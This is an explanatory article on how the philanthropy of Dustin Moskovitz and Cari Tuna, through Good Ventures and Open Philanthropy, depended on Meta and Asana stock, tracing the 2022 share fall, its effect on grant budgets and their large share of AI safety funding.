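# How Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy depended on Meta and Asana stock

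## The donors, their foundation and the terms used for its money

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook (now Meta) and the work-management software company Asana, and Tuna is a former Wall Street Journal reporter. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, researches causes and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of the grants. Through this arrangement the couple became the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. They also fund work on malaria, farm animal welfare, pandemics and housing policy.

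The fortune came from shares in technology companies, mainly Meta, and the grant budget has moved with their prices. The assets that Open Philanthropy expected to direct fell by roughly half over 2022, according to its chief executive's annual review, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024).

Moskovitz and Tuna met in 2009, after he had left Facebook to start Asana. A year later they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. They founded Good Ventures in 2011. Moskovitz and Tuna recall in *Our Story* that most people advised them to follow their passions, which did not get them far. They changed course because of a conversation with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about how cheaply iodised salt prevents intellectual disability. They wanted to find more problems of that kind.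 GiveWell and Good Ventures began to look for them together, named the joint project Open Philanthropy in 2014, and made it an independent organisation three years later.

### Who recommends and who pays

Good Ventures has no employees. Open Philanthropy's staff choose causes, investigate applicants and write up recommendations, and the couple's money pays for the grants. Legally, the donors make the final decisions. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy is not a foundation and does "not ultimately control the distribution of Cari and Dustin's personal resources", though he expected them to keep giving its advice great weight.

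Tuna and Moskovitz sit on the boards of both Open Philanthropy, the adviser, and Good Ventures, the foundation that pays. Tuna chairs the four-member board that governs Open Philanthropy's main company, and its other members are Moskovitz, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, who co-founded GiveWell. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* lists a board of three: Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital.

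The donors have reviewed individual grants more closely at some times than at others. At first, staff got approval by emailing Tuna. Later, staff made many decisions on their own, but in March 2024 Berger said some of those decisions would again reflect the couple's views. On the largest question, how much should go to each broad area of work, staff make a recommendation and the donors choose. So when Open Philanthropy writes of "our assets", it means money it expects to advise on but that belongs to other people or legally separate bodies.

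### From a founder's share to a grant

A founder's shares cost almost nothing at the start, so nearly the whole price counts as taxable gain when the founder sells. If Moskovitz sells 100 dollars' worth of Meta stock, federal tax alone can take more than a fifth, and he can give away or invest the rest. If he gives the shares to a foundation instead, he owes no tax on the gain. The foundation then sells the shares and pays less than 2 per cent of the proceeds in tax, which leaves nearly the full 100 dollars for grants.

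The foundation can hold the cash, reinvest it or keep the donated shares for a time, so years may pass between the gift and the grant. The last step is a payment to a grantee such as Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood received $36 million on Coefficient's recommendation in November 2025.

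Several legal entities can make that payment. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* describes the arrangement, as does *Our Structure*, published under the organization's new name, Coefficient Giving.

| Vehicle | What it is | What it does with the money |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | A private foundation, created in 2012 | Makes grants; US law obliges it to pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year |
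| Good Ventures LLC | A for-profit investment firm, also from 2012 | Invests for social benefit and donates its net earnings to the foundation |
| Donor-advised fund | An account at a public charity, in this case the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | The charity owns the money and makes grants on the donors' advice |
| Action Fund | A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4) in the tax code | Can pay for lobbying, which a private foundation may not do |
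| Open Philanthropy Advisors, now Coefficient Giving Advisors | A public charity | Houses funds that pool several donors' money |
| Personal money | Whatever the couple still own | They can give, invest or keep it |

Moskovitz also gives outside this system. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from Manifund, lists him as the source of 29 million dollars in the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Until then, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had been the grant programme's only funder.

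The type of entity donors use affects how much outsiders can find out. A private foundation files a public tax return that lists its investments and grants. Donor-advised funds do not report these for each account, and a private company does not have to publish them at all. Even with complete records, nobody could trace a particular grant to a particular Meta or Asana share unless the donors had set aside the proceeds of that share for the grant, because cash from different sales mixes.

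### Net worth, foundation assets and available assets

Discussions of the couple's money use three different totals. Net worth is what magazines estimate Moskovitz and Tuna personally own. Foundation assets are the money they have given to Good Ventures that it has not yet spent. "Available assets" is Open Philanthropy's term for everything it expects its main donors to give through it, wherever the money is now held.

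*Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, a November 2025 Fortune article by Coacci, put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $10 billion and the money already in the foundation at another $10 billion, so a rich list would have shown only about half of the total. Published estimates of his wealth also differ. In November 2022 Moskovitz tweeted that Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's. The tweet is reproduced in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

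Available assets should be the best guide to future grants, but outsiders cannot calculate the figure. It depends on how much of their wealth the couple will actually give, how much tax they will pay in the process, and how much they will give through other channels. Open Philanthropy has described changes in the figure as percentages without giving the dollar total.

A fall in one company's share price can affect net worth, foundation assets and available assets differently. In a hypothetical case, a founder owns 8 billion dollars of shares in one company and 2 billion of other investments, has already put 5 billion in a foundation with a broad mix of assets, and plans to give everything away. Ignoring tax, net worth is 10 billion, foundation assets are 5 billion and available assets are 15 billion. If the company's shares lose 60 per cent of their value and nothing else changes, the founder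 loses 4.8 billion. Net worth falls by 48 per cent and available assets by 32 per cent, while foundation assets stay the same.

The 60 per cent in this example is a drawdown, the fall in an asset's price from an earlier high. Recovering from a drawdown takes a larger percentage gain than the fall itself, so a share that drops from 100 to 40 has to rise 150 per cent to return to 100. The founder also has a concentrated holding, a portfolio in which one company's shares make up a large part of the value. Those shares are 80 per cent of the founder's net worth but only 53 per cent of available assets, because the foundation had already diversified. A donor's wealth can therefore depend heavily on one share while the grant budget depends on it much less. The reverse can be true if the foundation has kept the shares it received.

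### Giving it all away

Many foundations aim to last forever by living off their investment returns. Moskovitz and Tuna intend to spend down, which means giving away the capital itself within a set time, in their case their own lifetimes. The Giving Pledge asks for half of a signatory's wealth. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the couple aimed to give away the majority of their net worth while they lived. By July 2022 their stated aim had grown to "virtually all of their wealth" (Berger and Favaloro 2022, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*). In a letter on the Good Ventures website, they promise to continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door". The promise doesn't legally bind the wealth they still own, but they can't take back money already in the foundation or a donor-advised fund.

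The amount a foundation can give each year depends on how soon it plans to spend all its money. Ignoring inflation, a foundation with 10 billion dollars earning 7 per cent a year can give 700 million a year without touching its capital. It can give about 725 million a year if it plans to spend everything over 50 years, and about 944 million if it plans to do so over 20. Moskovitz and Tuna were only 41 and 40 in late 2025, and Berger and Favaloro used a 50-year horizon in their planning because the couple were young. By then, the couple had given well below the pace needed to use up their fortune. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview from Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, Tuna described them as only now approaching "a spend-down rate", with more than 5 billion dollars given away so far.

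For such a donor a lasting fall in share prices takes grants off a lifetime's list. Somebody has to decide which ones.

### The bar

Open Philanthropy's bar is the lowest expected good per dollar at which it will still make a grant. Berger and Favaloro describe ranking every possible grant from best to worst and setting money aside for each in turn until the money runs out. The bar is the expected good per dollar of the last grant funded.

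Open Philanthropy measures its global health grants in multiples of the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns 50,000 dollars a year. A grant at 1000x does 1,000 times as much good per dollar. The scale uses a logarithmic utility function, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to income. A dollar given to someone living on 500 dollars a year therefore scores 100x (50,000 ÷ 500), and a 1000x grant does ten times as much good per dollar as that. Berger equated 2000x with one extra year of healthy life for about 50 dollars, so 1000x corresponds to about 100 dollars per healthy year.

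Take five invented grants that cost 20 million dollars each, and three possible budgets:

| Grant | Good per dollar | Budget of $80m | Budget of $60m | Budget of $40m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3000x | funded | funded | funded |
| B | 1600x | funded | funded | funded |
| C | 1150x | funded | funded | – |
| D | 1050x | funded | – | – |
| E | 700x | – | – | – |
| **The bar** | | **1050x** | **1150x** | **1600x** |

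When the budget falls from 80 to 60 million, grant D drops out and the bar rises from 1050x to 1150x, although D is as good as it was before. Halving the original budget to 40 million also removes C but leaves A and B unaffected. Because the weakest grants are cut first, A and B still do 68 per cent of the good that all four would have done.

The real exercise is much rougher. Nobody can list the grants of the next 50 years, so Open Philanthropy used a model with many assumptions instead. It also keeps separate bars for its two large portfolios. One is global health and wellbeing, which includes development, animal welfare, science and related policy. The other covers AI risk, biosecurity and building the communities that work on them. Open Philanthropy called this second portfolio longtermist until 2023 and has since called it global catastrophic risks.

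### How much of AI safety the couple paid for

AI safety received a modest share of the couple's giving, but their money made up a very large part of the field's funding. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025, Open Philanthropy had donated about 2.8 billion dollars since 2017, including about 336 million, or 12 per cent, for AI safety. The survey's 2023 figures are the closest to the 2022 downturn that allow the main funders to be compared. That year Open Philanthropy gave about 46 million dollars to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants and was itself partly funded by Open Philanthropy, gave 4.3 million. Open Philanthropy thus supplied 57 per cent of the three funders' combined total.

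The percentage is rough because it leaves out individual donors and the safety teams inside AI companies, and because a single multi-year grant can greatly change a year's total. For example, Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?* puts Open Philanthropy's AI risk funding at 82 million dollars in 2021. In 2022 Open Philanthropy also briefly had a competitor of similar size, the Future Fund, which was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Future Fund gave about 32 million dollars to AI safety between February and August, and closed in November when FTX went bankrupt.

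In 2025 the funders in Manifund's table gave about 566 million dollars to AI safety, of which 409 million, or 72 per cent, came from Coefficient Giving. Some of that 409 million came from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over 1 billion dollars across all causes that year, and Tuna said that over 200 million of it came from these other donors. If AI safety had the same mix of donors as everything else, the couple's own share of the table's total was nearer 58 per cent. Even in the extreme case where about 200 million from other donors all went to AI safety, the couple would still have given more than three times as much as the next funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, which gave 60 million.

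The term "largest funder" therefore still holds at the end of 2026, though others are growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives commitments of 168 million dollars for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 351 million in 2025, with more than 1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's forecasts for all funders in 2026 add up to about 1.85 billion. Coefficient's share would be 54 per cent, and the couple's would be somewhere above 40 per cent if the mix of donors stayed as it was in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is second with an expected 250 million. Berger estimated in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that this foundation and the donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic together hold perhaps 400 billion dollars in philanthropic assets, about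 twenty times what *Fortune* counted for Moskovitz and Tuna.

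## 2004 to 2021: from founder's shares to a plan for rapid growth

Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg were room-mates when they launched Facebook in 2004, according to Coacci, and Moskovitz went on to start Asana in 2008. By 2021 most of the couple's money was in Facebook shares that Moskovitz had kept, a large stake in Asana, and a foundation with 4.4 billion dollars. They also made an early investment in the AI developer Anthropic that year. Public records are good for the foundation, patchy for the Asana stake, and almost absent for the Facebook shares after 2014.

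### The Facebook shares

Facebook first sold shares to the public in May 2012, at 38 dollars each. Moskovitz owned about 134 million shares, according to Fortune (2012), so his stake was worth 5.1 billion dollars. He owned about 7 per cent of all Facebook shares at the time. VentureBeat reported his stake in the company as 7.6 per cent, but that figure, from the registration statement Facebook had filed with US regulators that February, was his percentage of the Class B shares, which belonged to founders and early backers and carried ten votes each. He had little say over the company because an agreement let Zuckerberg vote Moskovitz's shares.

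Moskovitz planned to sell very little of his stake when Facebook went public. Facebook (2012) announced an offering of 421 million shares, some sold by existing shareholders but none by Moskovitz. The banks running the sale could buy up to 63 million more within 30 days, and he had agreed to supply some of those. Primack (2012), in *Facebook IPO*, calculated that if the banks bought them all, Moskovitz would receive $285 million and keep shares worth $4.8 billion. In that case he would sell less than 6 per cent of his stake, while Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, would sell half of his.

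Over the next two years Moskovitz's holding shrank by more than that. In early 2014 he reported control of 95.4 million shares, according to Adweek's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Controls 4.71% Of Outstanding Shares*. That was 38 million fewer than before the flotation, a fall of 29 per cent. (The percentages from 2012 and 2014 have different bases, so the share counts are the better guide.)

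The 2014 report was a Schedule 13G, a form for investors who own more than 5 per cent of a class of a company's shares. Moskovitz's stake had dropped to 4.71 per cent, below that threshold. He was also neither a director nor an executive of Facebook, so the company no longer had to list him in its annual proxy statements. The 2014 report is the last public count of his Facebook shares.

It is unclear where the 38 million shares went. The banks' option could account for at most 7.5 million. Some of the others probably went to Good Ventures, which received $253 million from its donors in the two years to June 2014. Even if all of that was Facebook stock valued at only half the flotation price, it would amount to about 13 million shares. That leaves at least 17 million that he may have sold, given to a donor-advised fund or moved into a trust he did not control.

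He still had 71 per cent of his original shares in 2014. Anyone estimating his wealth in 2021 had to guess how many of those he had kept while the share price rose several times over.

### Asana, and his loans to it

Moskovitz founded Asana with Justin Rosenstein, who had also worked at Facebook. Before Asana went public, Moskovitz lent it money and bought its shares, as the company disclosed in the registration statement for its stock market listing. During that time it paid him almost nothing, with a salary of one dollar for the year to January 2020.

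In August 2017 one of Dustin Moskovitz's trusts lent Asana $15 million at 4.25% interest. Asana could repay the loan in shares, and in January 2018 it was converted into 2.9 million shares at $5.23 each. That month Moskovitz's trusts and investment company also bought shares at the same price in a funding round, and Asana put their purchases at $37 million. In November 2018 the trust bought another $7 million of shares at $8.19 each. It had also promised to lend Asana up to $75 million on request, and later raised the limit to $125 million, but Asana never borrowed any of this money.

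The trust that made the loans to Asana was set up in December 2005, and it held most of Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Facebook when Facebook went public. So the money he put into Asana very probably came from Facebook stock.

In 2020 he lent several times what he had put in between 2017 and 2019, through two notes due in 2025. FinancialReports' *Asana, Inc. Director's Dealing 2020* (2020), a copy of one of his insider filings, shows that the larger note could convert into 11.3 million shares at 31.58 dollars each. Another filing on FinancialReports shows that the second could convert into 5.7 million shares at 31.09 dollars each. At those prices the shares come to 534 million dollars, which probably includes the interest due by 2025.

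Asana joined the New York Stock Exchange on 30 September 2020 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders start to trade their shares but the company sells none and raises no money. That helps to explain why Asana borrowed so much from Moskovitz, its chief executive, that year. Fortune (2020) reported that the shares opened at 27 dollars and closed at 28.80, which valued the company at 5.5 billion dollars, counting options and similar claims. A funding round in 2018 had valued it at 1.5 billion. The first-day price was slightly below the price at which Moskovitz's notes would convert.

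A few days later he held 21.4 million Class B shares in his own name, according to FinancialReports' *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2020). They were about 11 per cent of the company and were worth 616 million dollars at the first day's closing price. His trusts held more, and the two notes would become another 17 million shares. Together these came to at least a fifth of Asana. The Class B shares also carried extra votes, 100 each until the listing, which gave him the kind of influence at Asana that he had given up at Facebook.

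In November 2021 Asana's shares traded above $140, about five times their first-day close. At that price, the shares Dustin Moskovitz had held in his own name a year earlier were worth about $3 billion. He now had two concentrated holdings, Meta and Asana, where he had started with one. Both were American technology companies, so a general fall in technology shares would reduce the value of both. He continued to buy Asana shares in 2022.

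### What the foundation received and spent

ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists totals from the foundation's tax returns (Form 990-PF) for each fiscal year ending June 30. The last column includes some running costs as well as grants.

| Year to June | Received from donors ($m) | Assets at year end ($m) | Paid out for charity ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 29 | 27 | 0 |
| 2014 | 225 | 261 | 2 |
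| 2015 | 226 | 491 | 8 |
| 2016 | 253 | 739 | 18 |
| 2017 | 279 | 1,015 | 77 |
| 2018 | 403 | 1,480 | 39 |
| 2019 | 552 | 2,114 | 106 |
| 2020 | 1,017 | 3,336 | 151 |
| 2021 | 270 | 4,384 | 168 |

Over these nine years the foundation received 3.25 billion dollars and paid out 570 million, so it mainly stored money for later grants. In the year to June 2021 it paid out 4.4 per cent of its average assets, close to the legal minimum. In the same year its investments rose in value by about 780 million dollars, nearly three times what the donors gave, and also produced income.

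The table excludes the couple's personal gifts, their donor-advised funds, and an older charity also called Good Ventures. According to ProPublica, that charity spent 100 million dollars in the year to October 2018 and ended that year with no assets.

### Stock or cash?

The yearly totals combine gifts of stock and cash, but a full return separates them in its schedule of contributors. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 lists 1.911 billion dollars from Moskovitz, including 1.907 billion in "publicly traded securities". It does not name the company or companies that issued them.

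Other figures in the return suggest that the gift was Meta stock. During the year the foundation sold publicly traded securities for 2.01 billion dollars, and their cost for tax purposes was only 235 million. For donated shares, that cost is what the donor originally paid, so most of the shares sold had cost the donor very little, as founder's shares do. Asana is a poor fit because a gift of 1.9 billion dollars would have equalled about a third of the company's value on its first trading day, and Moskovitz had paid substantial prices for many of his Asana shares.

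The foundation seems to have sold the gift almost at once. The return dates the gift to 15 June 2023, and by 30 June the foundation listed no Meta stock. It listed shares in hundreds of other companies, with Microsoft the largest at 281 million dollars. Its accounts, which record donated shares at their value when received, show a gain of only 7 million dollars on all its sales that year.

Giving the shares away before the sale saved a lot of tax. If Moskovitz had sold them himself, a 20% tax on the gain would have cost about $355 million. The foundation paid $26 million in tax on its investment income for the whole year.

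This return covers a year after the 2021 peak, and the foundation may have handled earlier gifts differently, but its income suggests that it had already diversified before the peak. In the year to June 2021 it earned 54 million dollars in dividends and interest from securities, or 1.4 per cent of its average assets. Meta paid no dividend until 2024, so a foundation with most of its money in Meta could hardly have earned that much. The risk of depending on one company's stock therefore came mainly from the shares the couple still owned themselves.

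Some Asana shares did reach the foundation. Its 2023 return lists a holding worth 37.9 million dollars, about 0.6 per cent of total assets, but does not record whether Moskovitz gave the shares or the foundation bought them. In September 2020, before the listing, he converted 3.9 million Class B shares into ordinary Class A shares, according to FinancialReports' *Asana, Inc. — Director's Dealing 2020* (2020). Owners usually do this before they sell shares or give them away, but the conversion itself is neither. None of these filings identifies a gift of Asana stock to Good Ventures, or a grant that Asana stock paid for.

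### The plan to triple grantmaking

In 2021 Open Philanthropy began to spend much faster. Karnofsky and Berger, who ran it jointly from June of that year, had expected to recommend over 200 million dollars in grants across their main areas, but they recommended over 400 million. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* set out plans to roughly double that amount in 2022, to about 800 million dollars, and triple it by 2025, to 1.2 billion a year.

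The 400 million dollars is much more than the 168 million that the foundation paid out in the year to June 2021. The two figures cover different twelve-month periods, other entities also pay for grants, and a recommendation can come long before the payment. The largest item in 2021 was a 300 million dollar commitment to GiveWell's recommendations, up from 100 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy left part of the 300 million to be allocated as GiveWell found suitable programmes.

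Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to give GiveWell's charities 500 million dollars in 2022, a figure that Berger and Favaloro revised that July. This was well over half of the planned total for the year, but funding for other areas would have grown faster. It would have risen from about 100 million dollars in 2021 to about 300 million in 2022, while funding for GiveWell's charities rose from about 300 million to 500 million. The other areas included AI safety, for which the published plan gave no separate target. Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2021 had gone to Redwood Research, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two policy centres, among others.

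To spend that much, Open Philanthropy needed more staff and more causes. Karnofsky and Berger had added 27 full-time employees since their previous review. They planned to hire more than 30 in 2022 and over 100 within four years. They had just opened programmes on South Asian air quality and global aid policy, and wanted to launch three more in global health and wellbeing during 2022. They also set aside 150 million dollars for the Regranting Challenge, a competition to enlarge the budgets of successful programmes at other foundations.

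Some of these plans would be easier to reverse than others. Open Philanthropy could give GiveWell less in a bad year without laying off staff, but new programme officers and the organisations that came to rely on their grants would need money every year.

### What the plan assumed about the money

Karnofsky and Berger published no estimate of available assets and no forecast for Meta or Asana shares. By a rough calculation, the plan needed about 16.6 billion dollars. This assumes that the donor gives 1.2 billion a year, earns 7 per cent a year and spends everything over 50 years, and it ignores inflation.

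The foundation had $4.4 billion in June 2021. At the same rate of return and without new gifts, it could have paid out $1.2 billion a year for just over four years. Unless donor-advised funds held much more than anyone has reported, most of the money for the plan had to come from wealth the couple had not yet given away, and much of that was in Meta and Asana stock. The plan therefore depended on those shares keeping much of their value until the couple donated them.

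Faster spending made sense even for a donor who thought share prices were too high. Moskovitz and Tuna would have had to speed up at some point whatever the market did, because they planned to spend down their fortune and their foundation had so far received almost six dollars for every dollar it paid out. Share prices mattered more for how far the budget could rise. If the $16.6 billion were halved, the same calculation would give a budget of about $600 million a year, less than Open Philanthropy intended to recommend in 2022.

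## 2022: how far Meta and Asana fell, and what that did to the donors' wealth

Meta's share price fell 64 per cent in 2022, and Asana's fell 82 per cent. The plan to triple grantmaking had depended on these shares. The money Open Philanthropy expected to direct fell by almost half, so the couple's other holdings must have done better than the two stocks.

### The prices

Meta's shares peaked in September 2021 and Asana's on 9 November. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite show how the wider market did.

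| | Meta | Asana | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 peak | $381 | $143 | – | – |
| End of 2021 | $336 | $75 | 4,766 | 15,645 |
| Late June 2022 | – | $18 | 3,785 | 11,029 |
| November 2022 | $89 (low) | – | 3,720 | – |
| Late December 2022 | $120 | $14 | 3,822 | 10,476 |
| Change over 2022 | −64% | −82% | −20% | −33% |

The Meta prices, from Macrotrends' *Meta Platforms*, include a tiny downward adjustment for later dividends. Macrotrends' *Asana* gives that company's record close. Asana's year-end prices come from applying the yearly returns in *Asana, Inc. (ASAN) Stock Total Returns* to its first-day close of $28.80. The June price is what Asana's finance chief received for shares sold on 22 June, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Tim M. Wan* (2022). Most of the index levels come from daily summaries by the Associated Press (2022), the last of which, for 22 December,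 put the Nasdaq's loss for the year at 33 per cent. The S&P 500's November level is its close on the 3rd, from KTAR's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/3/2022* (2022).

At its low, Meta's stock was 77 per cent below its peak and needed to more than quadruple to recover. Asana's stock ended the year 90 per cent below its peak and needed to rise tenfold.

### Why the two shares fell

Rising interest rates hurt both companies. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was raising rates to bring down inflation, and investors worried that this would slow the economy. On 5 May the S&P 500 had its biggest loss in almost two years, and technology shares fell the most, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday* (2022).

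Technology companies suffered more because investors often value them on profits they hope for, as Statista's *Tech Stocks in 2022* explains. If investors who wanted a return of 7 per cent a year start to want 9, the value to them of a dollar of profit due in two years drops from 87 cents to 84, a loss of about 4 per cent. The value of a dollar due in 15 years drops from 36 cents to 27, a loss of 24 per cent.

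Asana was still losing money, so most of its value depended on profits far in the future. Asana (2022) reported that revenue rose 67 per cent in the year to January 2022, and in September the company reported 51 per cent growth for the quarter to July. Interest rates alone could hardly have caused the 82 per cent fall in its share price. Investors had probably also become less confident that the growth would last, or less willing to wait for profits.

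Meta was profitable, but in early February it reported quarterly revenue and profits that disappointed analysts, and it lost about $230 billion in market value. Barrett (2022), in *Meta’s historic stock drop cost Mark Zuckerberg $31 billion in net worth*, called this the largest one-day loss for any American company. By the end of the month the shares stood at $210, down 33 per cent since January, according to StatMuse's *what is the average price of meta stock in feb 2022*.

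On 27 October Meta's shares lost another quarter of their value. The company had just reported its second straight quarter of falling revenue, amid lower advertising sales and stiff competition from the video app TikTok, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/27/2022* (2022). Morris's *While chasing the metaverse, Mark Zuckerberg’s personal fortune has dropped* (2022) reports that Meta was also spending billions on the metaverse, its name for shared virtual-reality worlds. In its February results, though, Meta attributed its planned capital spending mainly to data centres, servers, networks and offices, with a significant increase for AI, and described its virtual-reality products as a minor factor.

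If Meta's stock had fallen 33 per cent, as the Nasdaq did, it would have ended the year at about $225 instead of $120. So roughly half of the loss per share was in line with the general fall in technology stocks, and the rest was particular to Meta.

### Moskovitz bought more Asana shares

Moskovitz added to his Asana stake before and during the fall. In July 2021 the company converted his $450 million in 2020 loans into shares at just above $31 each, when the shares were trading at $63, according to *Facebook Co-Founder Moskovitz Builds A Second Fortune With Asana*, a Bloomberg article reprinted by Financial Advisor. He had also started buying shares on the open market that June, and by the end of September he held 76.6 million.

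By March 2022 these market purchases came to more than $1 billion, including one of nearly $90 million in December, according to Benzinga. A copy of his February filing shows that he was buying under a Rule 10b5-1 plan (PortfolioSavvy, 2022). Company insiders set up such plans in advance to guard against accusations of trading on private information. On 18 February he paid between $67 and $70 a share for stock that was worth about $14 a share at the end of the year.

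On 31 March Moskovitz owned 90 million shares, or 47 per cent of the company, according to Asana's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022). He also controlled 1.6 million more as trustee of two trusts in the name of his co-founder, Justin Rosenstein. Most of his shares carried ten votes each, which gave him 73 per cent of the vote.

He then seems to have stopped buying on the open market. His September filing lists 39.1 million Class A shares in his own name, which is exactly the number he held in March plus the 19.3 million he bought from Asana on 7 September.

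The September purchase was a private placement, in which a company sells new shares directly to a chosen buyer. Moskovitz paid $350 million, or $18.16 a share. The money went to Asana, which was still making losses and could use the cash, rather than to other shareholders, as it had when he bought shares on the market.

Because the buyer was Asana's chief executive, chair and controlling shareholder, a committee of independent directors considered the deal and recommended it. Asana's *Form 8-K* (2022) describes the limits he accepted in return:

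- Asana votes the new shares, and any he acquires later, in the same proportions as shareholders unconnected with him vote theirs.
- He may not buy the rest of the company unless an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders' votes approve.
- A majority of the board must be independent.

The placement therefore increased the amount he could gain or lose on Asana without giving him more control. It brought his holding to about 109 million shares, or roughly half of the company. That was over 40 per cent more shares than he had in September 2021, but the holding was worth about $1.5 billion at the end of 2022. The smaller 2021 holding would have been worth about $10.9 billion at the peak price.

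Each purchase put more money into one of the two stocks the couple already depended on. None of the filings lists the source of the cash. If Moskovitz sold Meta shares to raise it, he replaced one concentrated holding with another. If he used cash he already had or sold a broad mix of investments, he gave up some of the protection those assets offered. The falling price, by contrast, reduced his exposure, because he could lose much less on a stake worth $1.5 billion than on one worth $10.9 billion.

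Moskovitz could still give away the shares he bought for $350 million, so the purchase differed from spending that sum on grants, as Open Philanthropy did when it gave $350 million to GiveWell's charities that year after cutting a tentative plan for $500 million. By the end of December the new shares were worth about $265 million, so the purchase had reduced the money available for future giving by about $85 million, a loss that would shrink or grow with the share price.

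### What the press estimated

In autumn 2021 Bloomberg put Moskovitz's net worth at $26 billion, almost $8 billion of it in Asana, according to Financial Advisor. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Dustin Moskovitz* gives a similar estimate of $24 billion for September. By November 2022 Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's, as Moskovitz tweeted, so the rich lists were an unreliable measure of how much he had lost.

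Mark Zuckerberg's net worth fell 73 per cent between September 2021 and late October 2022, from $142 billion to $38 billion, according to Fortune (2022). Meta's shares fell by almost the same percentage in that period. If Moskovitz and Tuna had kept all their wealth in Meta, their money for grants would have fallen just as far.

### What Open Philanthropy reported

On 5 July 2022, Berger and Favaloro wrote that Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about 40 per cent since the end of 2021. They attributed the whole fall to the market, not to any change in the donors' plans. The following year, Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that available assets had lost "almost half their value over the course of 2022".

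Most of the loss came in the first half of the year. If the assets started at 100, they were at about 60 in early July. Taking "almost half" to mean a loss of 45 to 50 per cent, they were at 50 to 55 in December, a further fall of 8 to 17 per cent from the July level. So Open Philanthropy already knew about most of the loss when it raised its bar for global health grants in July, four months before it did the same for AI safety.

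The donors' 40 per cent loss was much larger than the market's. In the six months to the end of June, the S&P 500 fell 21 per cent and the Nasdaq 30 per cent. A foundation with all its money in an ordinary index fund would have kept about 80 dollars of every 100, compared with 60 for Open Philanthropy's donors.

Both of Open Philanthropy's percentages start from the end of 2021, when Asana was already down 48 per cent from its peak and Meta 12 per cent. Moskovitz had lost about $5.2 billion on paper in less than two months on the 76.6 million Asana shares alone. Open Philanthropy had drawn up its tentative budget for GiveWell in the autumn, before much of that decline. The drop in available assets since then was probably larger than the published figures, though Open Philanthropy has not published the asset values it used.

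### Karnofsky's two cautions

In November 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, confirmed that the fall in Meta's stock and other market movements had reduced the money available. He also warned against judging its size from the news.

He first cautioned that reports of the couple's net worth left out money already in foundations, which made Open Philanthropy's resources look substantially smaller than they were. The foundation had $4.4 billion in June 2021, equal to 17 per cent of Bloomberg's estimate for that autumn. Because the foundation had probably diversified, leaving it out would also exaggerate the percentage fall in the money available for grants.

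Karnofsky also cautioned that Meta made up a smaller part of the portfolio than some people seemed to assume. He gave no percentage, and it is unclear what those people assumed, so outsiders could not test the statement directly. But it fits the published totals. Meta lost 64 per cent in 2022 and Asana 82 per cent, so assets that lost less than half their value must have included a good deal besides those two stocks. They must also have included a good deal that did worse than the indexes.

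One reader asked him how much money was already in foundations, and whether most of it was in Good Ventures. Another asked whether the portfolio held more Meta than an index fund would. Neither question seems to have received a public answer with figures. The foundation's tax returns contain part of the answer to the first, but they leave out donor-advised funds. The couple's Meta holding had not been public since 2014, so outsiders had to estimate it from share prices and Open Philanthropy's two percentages.

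## July 2022: a higher bar for global health grants

On 5 July 2022 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give GiveWell's recommended charities $350 million that year, instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned. It also raised its bar for global health and wellbeing grants from about 1000x to between 1100x and 1200x. Berger and Favaloro justified both decisions by explaining how a funder that intends to spend all its money should respond to losing 40 per cent of its assets. In 2023 Open Philanthropy raised the bar again, to about 2000x, for several reasons that included the loss of assets.

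### From 50 years of grants to one number

The 1000x bar dated from November 2021, when the donors' shares were near their peak. Open Philanthropy had just changed how it valued health, mainly by doubling the value of a healthy year of life to $100,000. That change alone would have raised the bar to about 1300x. But Open Philanthropy's assets had grown, it expected other donors to give more, and it doubted that it could spend enough at much higher levels of cost-effectiveness. It therefore lowered the bar by about 20 per cent, back to roughly 1000x. The rise in July 2022 reversed part of that reduction.

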